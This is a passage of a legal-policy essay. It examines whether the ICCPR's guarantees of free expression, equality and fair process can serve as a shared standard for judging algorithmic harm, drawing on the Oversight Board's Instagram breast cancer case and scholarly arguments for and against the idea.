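# Freedom of expression, non-discrimination and procedural justice as legal standards for judging algorithmic harm

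## The three rights in the Covenant and how a breach is tested

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant) is a United Nations treaty in which 175 states have promised to protect, among other things, free expression, equality and fair legal process. Governments and companies now leave many decisions about people to software, such as which posts stay up, who gets a loan and how dangerous a defendant appears to a court. Some researchers and lawyers propose using the Covenant's three guarantees as a shared test of whether such a decision has wronged someone. One difficulty is that states joined the treaty, but companies make many of the decisions. Assessing the proposal requires knowing how the three guarantees are worded and how lawyers test for a breach of each.

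In October 2020, during a breast cancer campaign popular in Brazil, a user there posted a pink picture on Instagram with eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of them showing uncovered female nipples. Facebook, which owned Instagram, expressly allowed such images for breast cancer awareness. A machine learning classifier trained to find nudity in photos removed the post anyway, having failed to detect the words "Breast Cancer", in Portuguese, at the top of the image. The user appealed to Facebook without success, then to the Oversight Board, a body Facebook had set up to review its content decisions. These facts come from the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. According to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2023), the Board selected the case on 1 December 2020 and overturned the removal on 28 January 2021. Facebook had restored the post in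 early December, after the Board took the case and more than a month after the campaign ended.

The case raises three questions. Did Facebook have a good enough reason to restrict what the user said? Did it treat the user equally, given that its rules banned female nipples but not male ones, so an inaccurate classifier would mostly silence women? And could the user contest the decision before someone able to change it, given that Facebook had said publicly that not every appeal would get a human reviewer? Facebook told the Board to look at the outcome, and argued that it made no difference whether software or a human moderator had removed the post. The Board disagreed, and much of the later debate is about whether it was right.

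An automated decision here means a decision about a person or their speech that software makes or largely determines. To build a classifier, engineers fit a model to labelled examples. The model gives each new item a score, and the software acts on items that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more forbidden nudity but also more permitted material, such as cancer leaflets. Platforms also use matching, in which software stores an image that a moderator has judged to break the rules in a bank and then removes copies of it, so one moderator's mistake can lead to many wrongful removals. Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* reports that Meta (Facebook's later name) left a political cartoon in such a bank until the Board took up the matter, although users had been winning their appeals. Credit scores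 and courtroom risk scores work in much the same way as a classifier, but they rate people, and a human being often signs the final decision.

### The treaty and its Committee

The UN General Assembly adopted the Covenant on 16 December 1966, and it came into force on 23 March 1976. The jurist Christian Tomuschat, in *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, traces it to the aftermath of the Second World War, when it was clear that national governments could fail in their duty to protect their own citizens, or even murder them. Because of that origin, its drafters saw the state as both the danger and the party that would have to put things right.

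The Covenant had 175 parties as of March 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). The latest was Oman, which ratified it in December 2025. The United States is a party. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so the treaty does not bind China.

The Human Rights Committee monitors compliance with the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). It is separate from the Human Rights Council, a UN body made up of governments. Under Article 28 of the Covenant, the states parties nominate and elect the Committee's eighteen members, who serve "in their personal capacity", as independent experts. The Committee examines the reports that states must file on how they carry out the Covenant, publishes general comments that interpret an article for all states, and decides complaints from individuals.

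General comments are influential, but their legal basis is only a phrase in Article 40(4), under which the Committee sends states "such general comments as it may consider appropriate". States may respond with observations. A general comment is therefore authoritative but not itself binding. The Covenant's articles are short, and nearly everything that lawyers call "the Covenant's test" for a right comes from these comments and from decided complaints.

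A person can complain to the Committee only about a state that has joined a second treaty, the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). By March 2026, 116 states had joined, but the United States had not. The person must give their name, claim to be the victim of a violation "by that State Party", and have first tried every remedy available in that state, unless those remedies take unreasonably long. The Committee will not take a case that another international body is already examining. The state then has six months to reply, and the Committee deliberates in closed meetings and sends its "views" to both sides.

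In *General Comment No 33* (2008), the UN Human Rights Committee concedes that it is not, as such, a judicial body, but maintains that its views are "an authoritative determination" by the organ that the Covenant charges with interpreting it. When the Committee finds a violation, it names a remedy and asks the state to report within 180 days on the steps it has taken. Some states have refused to comply, in whole or in part, and the Committee then responds with publicity and continued dialogue. Most states have no law giving the views effect in their own courts.

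The procedure is also slow and handles few complaints. At its March 2026 session the Committee decided 45, finding 11 inadmissible and a violation in all 34 that it decided on the merits. (That rate probably reflects which cases survive to the merits more than how states behave.) UN Geneva (2026) reported at the session's opening that the complaints prepared by the Committee's working group dated from 2017 to 2025. The Committee had also lost its autumn 2025 session to the UN's funding crisis, the first such cancellation in its 50-year history according to UN Geneva (2025). Nobody could expect a body like this to review deleted posts one by one. If the Covenant is to serve as a standard for automated decisions, legislatures, national courts, regulators or bodies like the Oversight Board will have to apply it in most cases.

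### Article 19 and the three-part test

Article 19 opens with the right to hold opinions "without interference", to which the Covenant allows no exception. Its second paragraph covers expression, meaning the freedom to look for, receive and pass on "information and ideas of all kinds", regardless of borders, in speech, writing, print, art or any other medium. In *General comment No. 34* (2011), the main guide to both rights, the UN Human Rights Committee counts internet posts as protected expression and includes even what people find deeply offensive. The breast cancer picture is therefore plainly covered, but the third paragraph permits restrictions on expression, and almost all the argument is about those restrictions.

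A restriction is a breach unless it passes all three tests. The law must provide for it, it must serve one of the aims the paragraph lists, and it must be necessary, which the Committee takes to include being proportionate.

The first part, legality, concerns the rule itself, before its application to a particular post. The Committee accepts a norm as "law" only if it is accessible to the public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. The rule must also guide those who enforce it, so that they can tell which expression it covers, and it may not give them "unfettered discretion". These protections are separate, because a rule can be public and still leave enforcers free to do as they like.

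Applying this to Facebook, the Oversight Board found that the rules fell short. Instagram's short guidelines banned nudity, while the longer version made exceptions for mastectomy scars and breastfeeding. Only Facebook's separate Community Standards mentioned breast cancer awareness, and nobody had told Instagram's users that those standards took precedence. The removal notice cited only the Instagram guidelines, so a careful user who read it would have wrongly concluded that the post was forbidden.

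A government may restrict speech only to respect the rights or reputations of others, or to protect national security, public order, public health or morals. It must also apply each restriction only for the purpose for which it was made. But "the rights of others" is a broad phrase, which the Committee extends to human rights in general and to others as members of a community, and most restrictions with a respectable motive will fit at least one of the permitted aims. Facebook argued that its nudity rule helped to keep out child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. The Board accepted this as protecting the rights of others, though it noted that separate rules already banned both. It did not rely on Facebook's other stated reason, that nudity may upset some people.

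The third part of the test, necessity and proportionality, matters most. The Committee requires a restriction to be capable of achieving its protective purpose, to be the least intrusive means of doing so, and to be proportionate to the interest at stake. Two Canadian complaints show how it applies these requirements. The Committee rejected a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect the language of another community, because the authorities could have protected that language without prohibiting anyone's expression. It accepted the transfer of a schoolteacher to a non-teaching post because he had published material hostile to a religious community and children of that faith attended school in the district.

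The state bears the burden of proof. It must show "in specific and individualized fashion" what the threat was and why this particular action was necessary, and establish "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The Committee allows no "margin of appreciation", the leeway that the European Court of Human Rights grants to national authorities. It gives special weight to debate about public figures. It also says that internet restrictions should generally target specific content, so banning an entire site is not normally permitted.

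That is a demanding standard, and it presupposes somebody who looked at the case and had a reason. Facebook had none to offer, since it agreed that the removal was a mistake, and the Board held that removing information of public interest without cause cannot be proportionate. What it went on to say about automation is more interesting. It accepted that software is essential for detecting content that may break the rules, and that software may need to act at once against child abuse images. Its complaint was about automated removal without safeguards, and the safeguards it wanted were an internal audit of removals and the chance to appeal to a human being. On this reading a classifier can make mistakes and still be a proportionate tool, provided that the company looks for the mistakes and repairs them. (The repairs have been slow. In a later case the Oversight Board was still pressing the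 recommendations it had made in this one, and still finding inconsistent treatment of posts about women's health.)

### Equality in Articles 2(1) and 26

The Covenant has two similar general guarantees against discrimination. Article 2(1) requires states to secure the Covenant's rights to everyone "without distinction of any kind". Article 26 makes everyone equal before the law and entitled to its equal protection without discrimination. Both articles name the same grounds: race and colour, sex, language, religion, opinions (political or not), national or social origin, property, birth and "other status". The words "such as" and "other status" indicate that both lists are open. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the Committee held that the two articles cover sexual orientation, which neither mentions.

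Article 2(1) applies only when someone is denied equal enjoyment of another Covenant right, whereas Article 26 applies independently of the other rights. If a scoring model rejects a woman's loan application because of her sex, Article 2(1) does not help her, because the Covenant contains no right to a loan. But the second sentence of Article 26 requires the law to "prohibit any discrimination" and guarantee everyone effective protection against it, so a state that let banks do this with impunity would face a credible claim that it had breached the Covenant. Germany and Turkey limited their exposure to such claims when they accepted the complaints procedure, by excluding complaints under Article 26 except where they concern rights found elsewhere in the Covenant.

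Under the Committee's general comment No. 18, treating people differently on a protected ground breaches Article 26 unless the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate under the Covenant. Under the Committee's later decisions, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group also breaches Article 26, regardless of intent, unless it has a reasonable and objective justification. Both tests depend heavily on what counts as reasonable.

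Article 2(1) was enough for the Board in the Instagram case because expression is a Covenant right. The case combined two complaints, one about Facebook's rule, which openly distinguished between male and female nipples, and one about the classifier, which enforced that rule inaccurately. Every wrongful removal under a rule about women's bodies affects images of women, so an error rate that looks modest overall can still burden women heavily.

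### A fair hearing and an effective remedy

Article 14(1) states that all persons are equal before courts and tribunals. Its central guarantee is that everyone is entitled to a fair and public hearing before a "competent, independent and impartial" tribunal established by law. This guarantee applies only to decisions on a criminal charge against a person or on that person's rights and obligations "in a suit at law".

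It is fairly clear when proceedings count as criminal, and defendants in them have further guarantees, including the presumption of innocence, enough time and facilities to prepare a defence, the chance to examine witnesses, and review of conviction and sentence by a higher tribunal. A judge's use of a risk score at sentencing falls within criminal proceedings, and a defendant can argue that he needs to know how the score was produced in order to challenge it.

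"Suit at law" is much harder to define. The phrase refers to non-criminal disputes over rights and obligations, and part of the Committee's general comment No. 32 explains which disputes qualify. Disputes over contracts or property clearly do. An applicant whom a bank turns down may have had no legal right to the loan, and an appeal against Instagram's moderators resembles a suit at law even less. Tellingly, the Board did not include Article 14 among the standards it considered, although it dealt at length with the user's inability to reach a human reviewer.

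It relied on the right to a remedy instead. Under Article 2(3), each state must ensure that anyone whose Covenant rights are violated has "an effective remedy", have a competent authority decide claims for a remedy, and enforce remedies once granted. That authority may be judicial, administrative or legislative, so Article 2(3) is looser than Article 14, which requires an independent tribunal. It is also wider because it applies to every right in the Covenant and requires neither a criminal charge nor a suit. However, a person who wants a remedy must show that some other Covenant right is at stake.

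The Oversight Board interpreted the right to an effective remedy broadly. Facebook had argued that the case was moot because it had restored the user's post. The Board answered that the post was restored in December, too late for its October campaign, and that the user still had "a right to be heard and to receive a fully reasoned decision". On this reading, an effective remedy requires timeliness and reasons as well as the right result. Whether a private company owes anyone such a remedy is a separate question.

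### Whom the Covenant binds, and what counts as a violation

The parties to the Covenant are states, and under Article 2(1) each undertakes "to respect and to ensure" the rights in it. A state respects a right by not infringing it; for example, a ministry must not order a platform to delete lawful criticism of the minister. To ensure the right, the state must also act, including towards private parties. In general comment No. 34, the UN Human Rights Committee tells states to protect people from private acts that would impair free expression, but only to the extent that the right is "amenable to application between private persons or entities", which leaves much of this duty's scope unsettled.

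No article places a similar obligation on companies. The closest passages are a line in the preamble about the individual's duties to others and Article 5, which denies any "State, group or person" a right to destroy the rights of others. No one could have brought a complaint against Facebook before the Committee. The Oversight Board applied Article 19 to Facebook through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Board describes as a voluntary framework. That is why the Board worded its decision in terms of what Facebook "should" do.

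Harm, interference and violation are different things, though writers on algorithms often use the words interchangeably and the Board's decision contains language of all three kinds. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as money lost, a missed diagnosis or an audience that never saw the picture. An interference is an act that limits a person's exercise of a protected right. A violation is a breach of an obligation by the party that bears it, which under the Covenant is a state. For expression, a violation is usually either an interference by the state that it cannot justify under the three-part test or a wrongful failure by the state to protect someone from private interference.

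Harm, interference with a right and violation of a right do not always occur together. A café that drops down a map service's rankings may lose half its customers, which is a harm, perhaps a grave one, but does not involve a Covenant right. A police force that deletes a post nobody had read has interfered with expression and, without a justification, has violated Article 19, even though any loss would be hard to find. A court that orders the removal of a credible death threat interferes with the speaker's expression, and he probably considers himself harmed, but the order does not violate his rights.

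The Brazilian user suffered a harm, and also an interference if one accepts that a private company can interfere with expression. However, only a state can violate the Covenant. If Brazilian law had required Facebook to filter out all nudity, Brazil would have had to justify the removal under each part of the three-part test. As far as the Board's account goes, Brazil had no such requirement, so the only remaining claim would be that it failed in its duty to protect the user from Facebook. That claim would concern the laws, regulators and courts that Brazil provided, and the classifier's mistake would be only the first piece of evidence.

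## The case for the Covenant as a common standard of algorithmic harm

Before anyone can hold a court, a bank or a platform to account for what its software did, people have to agree on what counts as a wrong. Lawyers who want to judge automated decisions by the Covenant think human rights law already contains a definition that most governments have accepted, though they know the Covenant binds only states. The legal scholars Lorna McGregor, Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng set out this argument at length in 2019. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, ranks their article among the early comprehensive attempts to apply human rights law to algorithmic decisions.

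### From "bias" to a violation

McGregor, Murray and Ng argue that the literature on "algorithmic accountability" lacks a shared definition of harm. Most proposals had called for transparency, for instance by publishing a model's logic or opening it to outside audit. The three accept that transparency is necessary, but an auditor with full access still needs to know what to look for, and the literature offered only "harm", "unfairness" and "bias", which different writers used in different senses. A statistician calls an estimate biased if it errs systematically in one direction, while other people call any unwelcome preference a bias. An engineer cannot tell from either usage whether a bias is unlawful. Companies then choose their own "community values", which might include privacy and leave out free expression. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and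 colleagues (2022) cite a survey that supports this criticism of the literature. The 146 papers it covered, all on bias in language software, contained little discussion of why the bias was harmful, or to whom.

Human rights law lists rights and has a test for each. Advocates of using it as the standard say that a system harms people when its use violates one of those rights, and lawyers have long practice in recognising violations. In discrimination cases, the tests also cover disadvantages that arise only from a combination of two grounds, such as sex and race. This definition is narrower than the ordinary idea of harm, but it makes someone answerable for each wrong it recognises.

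States have to answer for their own software and for failing to deal with abuse by private parties. Companies face only the "expectations" in the UN Guiding Principles. McGregor, Murray and Ng apply both to the whole life of a system, from the first idea to its use. Suppose that a firm builds a risk-scoring tool and sells it to a police force. The firm should look for foreseeable damage to rights and state the conditions of safe use, including the data the tool needs and how accurate it is. The police should then make their own assessment and keep to those conditions. If the firm did its part and the police misuse the tool, the police are responsible. If the police follow the instructions and the tool itself is at fault, the firm is. (This presupposes that somebody can find out which of them was at fault, so the three want monitoring built in at the design stage.)

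The remedies that McGregor, Murray and Ng describe also go beyond common engineering practice, in which a team that finds bias retrains the model and considers the matter closed. In human rights law, retraining only helps prevent the wrong from happening again. People the old model wronged still have a claim to reparation and need a body that will hear it. Many of them cannot prove that an algorithm affected them, so McGregor, Murray and Ng suggest that reasonable suspicion may need to be enough to bring a claim.

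### A sentencing tool with the bias taken out

The argument is most persuasive for criminal sentencing. Some American judges consult software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and critics have reported that such tools are biased against certain ethnic minorities. Suppose developers fixed this, so that the tool erred equally often and in the same ways for every group. Someone who judged it only by bias would then have no objection, but the Covenant also protects liberty and the right to a fair trial.

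Article 9 of the Covenant prohibits arbitrary detention. McGregor, Murray and Ng take this to mean that a court needs reasons specific to the person it locks up, and a risk score does not provide any. The software compares the defendant with people who have similar records and predicts from how they behaved. If 60 out of every 100 such people reoffended, all 100 would get the same score, and the judge could not tell from it whether this defendant belonged with the 60 or the 40. As for fair trial, a defendant can hardly challenge the score if the vendor treats the weights in its formula as a trade secret. (In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed such a score to inform a sentence but not to determine it.)

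The liberty objection may prove too much, since human decision-makers also generalise from other people. A judge does so when she expects a man with four convictions to offend again, and so do parole boards. The judge can, however, listen to the man's explanation of his convictions and change her mind. That is a good reason to leave the decision with a person, but a weaker reason for thinking that statistical prediction is inherently arbitrary.

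McGregor, Murray and Ng conclude that human rights law rules out some uses of algorithms altogether, and that decisions on sentencing, bail and parole can never depend on an algorithm alone, however accurate it is. They also conclude that no one may use software whose purpose or effect is unlawful discrimination, though this ban lasts only until the operator removes the effect. Software also may not do what would be unlawful for a human official. Their example is a Stanford study in which neural networks guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. Human rights law generally leaves it to individuals to identify their own orientation, so a state may not use a program to guess it, just as it may not have officials do so.

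Other uses are lawful only with safeguards, and may have to wait until these are in place. For content moderation, the three have in mind a team of people who review what the software flags. They insist that such review must work in practice, because a human "in the loop" may just approve every recommendation. A judge, for example, has a reason to follow a high risk score, since she knows she will be blamed if she releases the defendant and he commits another crime.

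Finally, McGregor, Murray and Ng conclude that people may bear more responsibility for systems whose behaviour nobody can predict, though some writers had suggested that they should bear less. The company or ministry chose to deploy the system knowing that it could not foresee the results. It must at least set clear limits on what the system can decide and have protections ready for when the system behaves unexpectedly. In practice, an operator could no longer excuse itself by pointing out how complex its own product is.

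The three concede that human rights law is no "panacea" and is not a ready-made or exclusive solution. They also concede that companies' duties under it are still developing, and that some problems belong to other fields, such as data protection. Global businesses operate in many jurisdictions, which leaves gaps in enforcement and makes it hard to get a remedy from them. Su, who is broadly sympathetic, adds that human rights law has a poor record of enforcement and of changing the structures behind inequality, and recommends "tempered expectations". These limits are serious, but most concern what happens after someone has identified a wrong, so they do less to weaken the claim that the law is good at identifying wrongs.

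### Findings that travel between legal systems

Computer scientists have also used the Covenant to define algorithmic harm. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, and found that the classifiers gave conflicting results for roughly 30% of texts. To explain why this matters, they defined harm as an infringement of free expression, non-discrimination or procedural justice. They based the definition on international human rights law for its "overarching global rules and common concepts", since a definition from one country's law would have made the finding hard to use elsewhere.

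With the Covenant as a common standard, the experiment would need to be done only once. A lawyer in Brazil could use the result in a dispute about a classifier that removes content in a transgender community's dialect, and a lawyer in France could use it in a dispute about nude art deleted as pornography. Each would add the local law. Gomez and colleagues admit that the Covenant applies primarily to states, but they argue that its principles still reach companies, partly through statutes such as the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act.

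The Covenant also lets them describe a wrong that error rates do not measure. They compare the classifier to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. Even when the coin gives the legally correct answer, the parties have not had a fair procedure. An engineer who counts only mistakes would record those cases as successes.

However, a finding is useful across jurisdictions only if the researchers have represented the law accurately. Gomez and colleagues call an algorithm discriminatory whenever it restricts one group's speech more than another's. The Human Rights Committee would also ask whether the difference has a reasonable and objective justification. A court in Brazil or France that applied the Committee's test would have to assess that justification before relying on the finding.

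Prabhakaran and colleagues, who worked at Google, DeepMind, Hugging Face and the research institute DAIR, turn to human rights because they are dissatisfied with their own field. Early research on algorithmic fairness dealt with American policing, lending, housing and education, and took its idea of discrimination from American law, including the Civil Rights Acts and the Fair Housing Act. It therefore concentrated on race and gender and paid little attention to religion or language, although human rights instruments list all of these together. An auditor trained this way might test a moderation tool for racial and gender disparities, find none, and approve it even though it silences speakers of a minority language. A country's law may also leave some groups unprotected, and researchers who rely on that law have no independent standard by which to criticise it.

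They also found little contact between the two fields. Among 138 papers and abstracts from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of FAT*, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness, one research paper and two tutorials engaged with human rights scholarship. Twelve more papers used the phrase "human rights" without engaging with that scholarship. Their proposal rests mainly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which is not a treaty, but the Covenant repeats the Declaration's list of protected grounds.

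*Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Kaye, 2018) had already applied the Covenant to AI. Kaye wrote it as the UN's Special Rapporteur on free expression, an independent expert who reports to UN bodies on that subject. He found that people seldom know that an algorithm has affected what they can say or see, so they cannot seek a remedy. Some platforms had also automated the complaints process, and he doubted that a program without discretion or independence could provide an effective remedy. He wanted operators to tell people which decisions software makes and to publish how much content it removes, how often human moderators approve its suggestions, and how often users successfully challenge a removal.

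Kaye also argued against the ethics codes that companies and governments were then producing in large numbers. In his United Nations report he calls ethics useful for working through particular problems but "not a replacement for human rights", which bind states by law. He suspected that people who favoured ethics were often resisting rights-based regulation, and noted with concern that a British parliamentary committee had published 200 pages on AI without mentioning human rights. He was also wary of comprehensive AI statutes, which might not suit such a fast-moving field, and thought that existing law might be flexible enough.

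According to ICNL's *UN Special Rapporteur's report on the regulation of user-generated content online* (2018), Kaye held that human rights law also helps companies resist authoritarian demands. A platform that refuses to delete a critic's post can cite a treaty that the government demanding the deletion may well have ratified, which carries more weight than the platform's own terms of service.

Kaye is less confident about feeds and search results. The right to hold opinions allows no exceptions, so nothing could justify a news-ranking algorithm that interfered with it. But he found hardly any case law on what counts as interference, and concluded that AI curation raised "more questions than answers". The Covenant comes with a detailed test for deleting posts but very little guidance on ranking them, although ranking affects far more of what people read.

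The proposal still has supporters. Rachovitsa (2025), in *AI and Human Rights*, again examines what states owe at each stage of a system's life, and also considers the European laws on AI and platforms that have appeared since Kaye wrote. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) presents a method, based on the UN Guiding Principles, for measuring the risk that a model's outputs pose to rights. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) restate the proposal most boldly in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, calling human rights one of the most "universally-agreed bodies of law" ever produced. Developers usually train language models on people's preferences or general ethical principles. Thais and colleagues would test models against legal obligations, which hold regardless of what a given population prefers.

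The pilot test covered the right to water, which belongs to a different treaty. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored about 50 to 57% overall on structured legal reasoning, and on the closed-form questions they did worst at recognising breaches of obligations. These results suggest that a company could not yet leave it to models like these to apply the standard, but they cover only three models and do not show that the law is unclear.

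### How common the standard is

Much of this case depends on the Covenant being a standard that countries share. According to a history in the United Nations legal library, the General Assembly adopted it with no abstentions. Support for human rights treaties in general is even broader. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) cites figures from the UN human rights office showing that every UN member has ratified at least one of the nine core treaties, and about 80% of countries have ratified four or more. Chatham House found, however, that many sets of AI principles leave human rights out, and that only around 15% of those that mention them use them as a framework.

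Some critics deny that human rights are universal, arguing that moral norms differ between cultures or that human rights are a Western product which Western governments use when it suits them. Prabhakaran and colleagues grant that Western states have used human rights selectively. They answer that anti-colonial movements used the language of human rights against those states, that people from the global South helped to build the institutions, and that the doctrine has some support in African, Islamic and Confucian thought as well as Western. They claim only what the political scientist Jack Donnelly calls "relative universality", which they take to mean a minimum that many traditions can endorse for their own reasons and add to. More recently, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, discusses AI in government within the international human rights framework in *Impact of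 Artificial Intelligence Systems on Good Governance* (2026).

China is a harder problem than the philosophical objection. It signed the Covenant on 5 October 1998, but Human Rights Watch (2013) criticised it for repeatedly promising to ratify the treaty without doing so. In one such promise, reported in China Daily's *China to ratify treaty 'soon'* (2008), Premier Wen Jiabao explained that the government was first bringing domestic law into line. *Why China Should Unsign the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (Lewis, 2020) proposes that other countries ask China to withdraw its signature. The Covenant does remain in force in Hong Kong and Macao, former British and Portuguese colonies, as Zhu (2014) explains in *The ICCPR Reporting Procedure in Special Administrative Regions of China*. A platform user in Hong Kong therefore has Covenant rights against the authorities that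 a user in Shenzhen does not.

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, but it declared that Articles 1 to 27, which contain all the rights, are "not self-executing", so nobody can enforce them directly in an American court unless legislation gives them effect. A defendant in Wisconsin who objects to a secret risk score has to rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process and cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee. This is awkward for the proposal, because many of the technology companies that write their own rules for AI are American.

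Advocates can reply that countries can share a standard even if it is not equally enforceable in each of them. Doctors in two countries can agree on what a fever is even if only one of the countries has a public hospital. On this view, an auditor in Shenzhen or Milwaukee can use the Covenant to identify and describe harm, while domestic law determines what the victim can do with the findings.

Governments behave somewhat as if this were true. The Human Rights Council reviews the record of every UN member, including those outside the Covenant. In China's review, which ended in 2019, other states criticised its practices and again urged it to ratify the Covenant. In November 2025 the United States refused to attend its own review. Mo (2025) reports in *China urges US to resume cooperation with UN human rights review mechanism* that China told it to come back and face its human rights problems.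 Criticising a rival is easy, so the two resolutions on AI that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, may be stronger evidence. According to Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact*, they recognise that AI affects human rights and that some uses are incompatible with those rights.

The reply is weaker where governments disagree about the standard itself. In a statement from about the time China signed, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepted that human rights are universal but insisted that their observance take account of each country's "specific conditions". The Human Rights Committee, however, gives states no margin of appreciation on free expression. When the United States ratified, it entered a reservation to Article 20, which requires states to prohibit incitement to racial or religious hatred, rejecting any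 duty to restrict speech that its Constitution protects. It also recorded its understanding that the Covenant allows distinctions by race, sex and the other listed grounds if they are, at minimum, "rationally related to a legitimate governmental objective". That test can be much easier to satisfy than the Committee's, which requires reasonable and objective criteria. A researcher who wanted one definition of discrimination for a lending model used in both Chicago and São Paulo would have to choose between the two tests.

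## The case that the Covenant's tests do not suit private companies

Even if every government read the Covenant the same way, companies would still have to apply tests that its drafters wrote for governments. Several legal scholars doubt this would work well. They write mostly about content moderation, where companies have gone furthest in adopting the language of human rights, so their arguments apply less directly to loans and courtroom risk scores.

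Few of these scholars reject human rights law outright. Douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, calls her article a "sympathetic critique". She thinks this law may be the least bad basis for platform rules, but that in hard cases it would seldom make a company do anything it did not already want to do. Benesch (2020), in *But Facebook’s Not a Country*, wants companies to conform to the law once experts have worked out which of its provisions fit them. Sander, in *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms*, supports the idea and sets out its difficulties at length. The least sympathetic is Griffin (2023), in *Rethinking rights in social media governance*, who thinks rights should not be the main framework for regulating social media at all. (Her target is mainly the European Union's law of fundamental rights, so only part of her argument carries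 over to the Covenant.)

### One post, two results

Douek asks whether consulting human rights law would make a platform's lawyer feel compelled to adopt a policy she would not otherwise have adopted. The law is clear that inciting genocide is wrong, but Facebook should recognize that without a treaty. Companies need guidance where reasonable people disagree, and Douek argues that the law is least definite in those cases.

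One of Douek's examples is Holocaust denial. In *Faurisson v. France* (1996), the Human Rights Committee found that France had not breached Article 19 by convicting an academic who denied the Holocaust. Fifteen years later, in general comment No. 34, the Committee wrote that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. Douek grants that a lawyer could explain this as a development in doctrine. But a company, which cannot convict anyone, would still have to decide what that development implies for its business.

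Suppose a user of a very large platform shares a link to a pamphlet claiming that historians invented most of the Holocaust's death toll, and adds that people should be free to ask questions. He has a few hundred followers and does not threaten anyone or call for any action. The platform's published rules prohibit denying or distorting the Holocaust. Two reviewers apply the three-part test. Both find the rule public and precise enough, and both accept that it protects the rights of others, here Jews, whom the pamphlet in effect accuses of lying about the murder of their relatives. They still have to decide whether restricting the post is necessary and proportionate.

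One reviewer removes the post. She reasons that if a state may convict a man for denial, a company may take the much milder step of removing a post, since the user keeps his liberty and his account and can publish the pamphlet elsewhere. A warning label would leave the link working. She worries about the cumulative harm of thousands of such posts, so she does not think she has to show that this one will lead to an attack.

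The other reviewer leaves the post up. He follows the general comment, which is more recent and addresses every state, and treats *Faurisson* as limited to its own facts. The Committee requires a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and he cannot find one in a remark to a few hundred people. He also concludes that removal is unnecessary because the platform can take less intrusive measures, such as no longer recommending the post and attaching a link to a museum's account of the evidence.

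The reviewers disagree about whether the reasons for keeping governments out of historical debate also apply to companies, and about whether to weigh a single post or the whole class of similar posts. The Covenant does not settle either point, and neither reviewer has made an obvious mistake. Facebook could probably have defended both of the policies it has had on Holocaust denial. For years it left such posts up, and the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad argued that human rights law offered the justification the company was struggling to find. In October 2020 it banned them, and it could have justified the ban with the first reviewer's reasoning.

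Human rights treaties can also conflict with one another. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation* (2019), Brenda Dvoskin compares how two regional systems treat software that blocks posts before anyone sees them. According to Douek, who uses the same example, the EU's Court of Justice has held that European law permits such filters in some cases and may require them, whereas the American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior restraint. Dvoskin concludes that Article 19 is compatible with both approaches, which leaves a company with users in Vienna and Buenos Aires to choose between them.

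Judges also often disagree when they apply the similar tests found in many constitutions, and few people take this as a reason to abolish proportionality. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a German politician's conviction for Holocaust denial, although the Committee's general comment supports the opposite result. The comparison with courts only partly helps the Covenant's defenders, because a higher court can usually settle a disagreement between two judges in one country, while two platforms have no common court above them. For this reason Douek wants outside institutions to help interpret the law. She expects companies left to themselves to exploit its vagueness.

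A better answer is that a duty to give reasons constrains a decision-maker even when it does not determine the result. To justify removal, the first reviewer had to claim that a label would not work, while the second had to claim that demoting the post would be enough. A platform has the data to check both of these factual claims. Benesch, following Aswad, thinks the necessity test would require companies to study whether their removals achieve anything and to share what they find.

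Benesch describes an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that Facebook's public rules banned hate speech against women while its internal rules allowed it against "subsets" such as female drivers. Neither reviewer could have defended such a secret exception under the test. Douek agrees that public reasoning is valuable but notes that most systems of constitutional review also require it, so it is a weak argument for the Covenant in particular.

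### What would show that the test is indeterminate

A single example shows only that the test can give two answers, and critics tend to choose hard cases. To measure how often reviewers disagree, a researcher could train them in Article 19, give them the same posts and background information, and have each decide alone. The percentage of posts they agreed on would overstate their consistency, because two people who each remove half the posts at random will agree about half the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. It is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If two reviewers each removed half the posts and agreed on 80% of all posts, kappa would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

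Most posts are easy to judge, so a random sample would make almost any test look reliable. The study would have to report results for contested posts separately. It would also need reviewers from several legal traditions, since graduates of one law school might agree because of their shared training. Most important, the same reviewers, or a matched group, should judge comparable posts under the company's ordinary rules. If they agreed just as often and removed the same posts, human rights law would have added nothing to the outcome, which is what Douek suspects.

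Neither Douek nor Benesch gives a figure of this kind. They argue from legal texts and good examples, which is normal in legal scholarship. But when Douek writes "many, if not most, difficult cases", she is estimating a frequency she has not measured.

### Aims that belong to states

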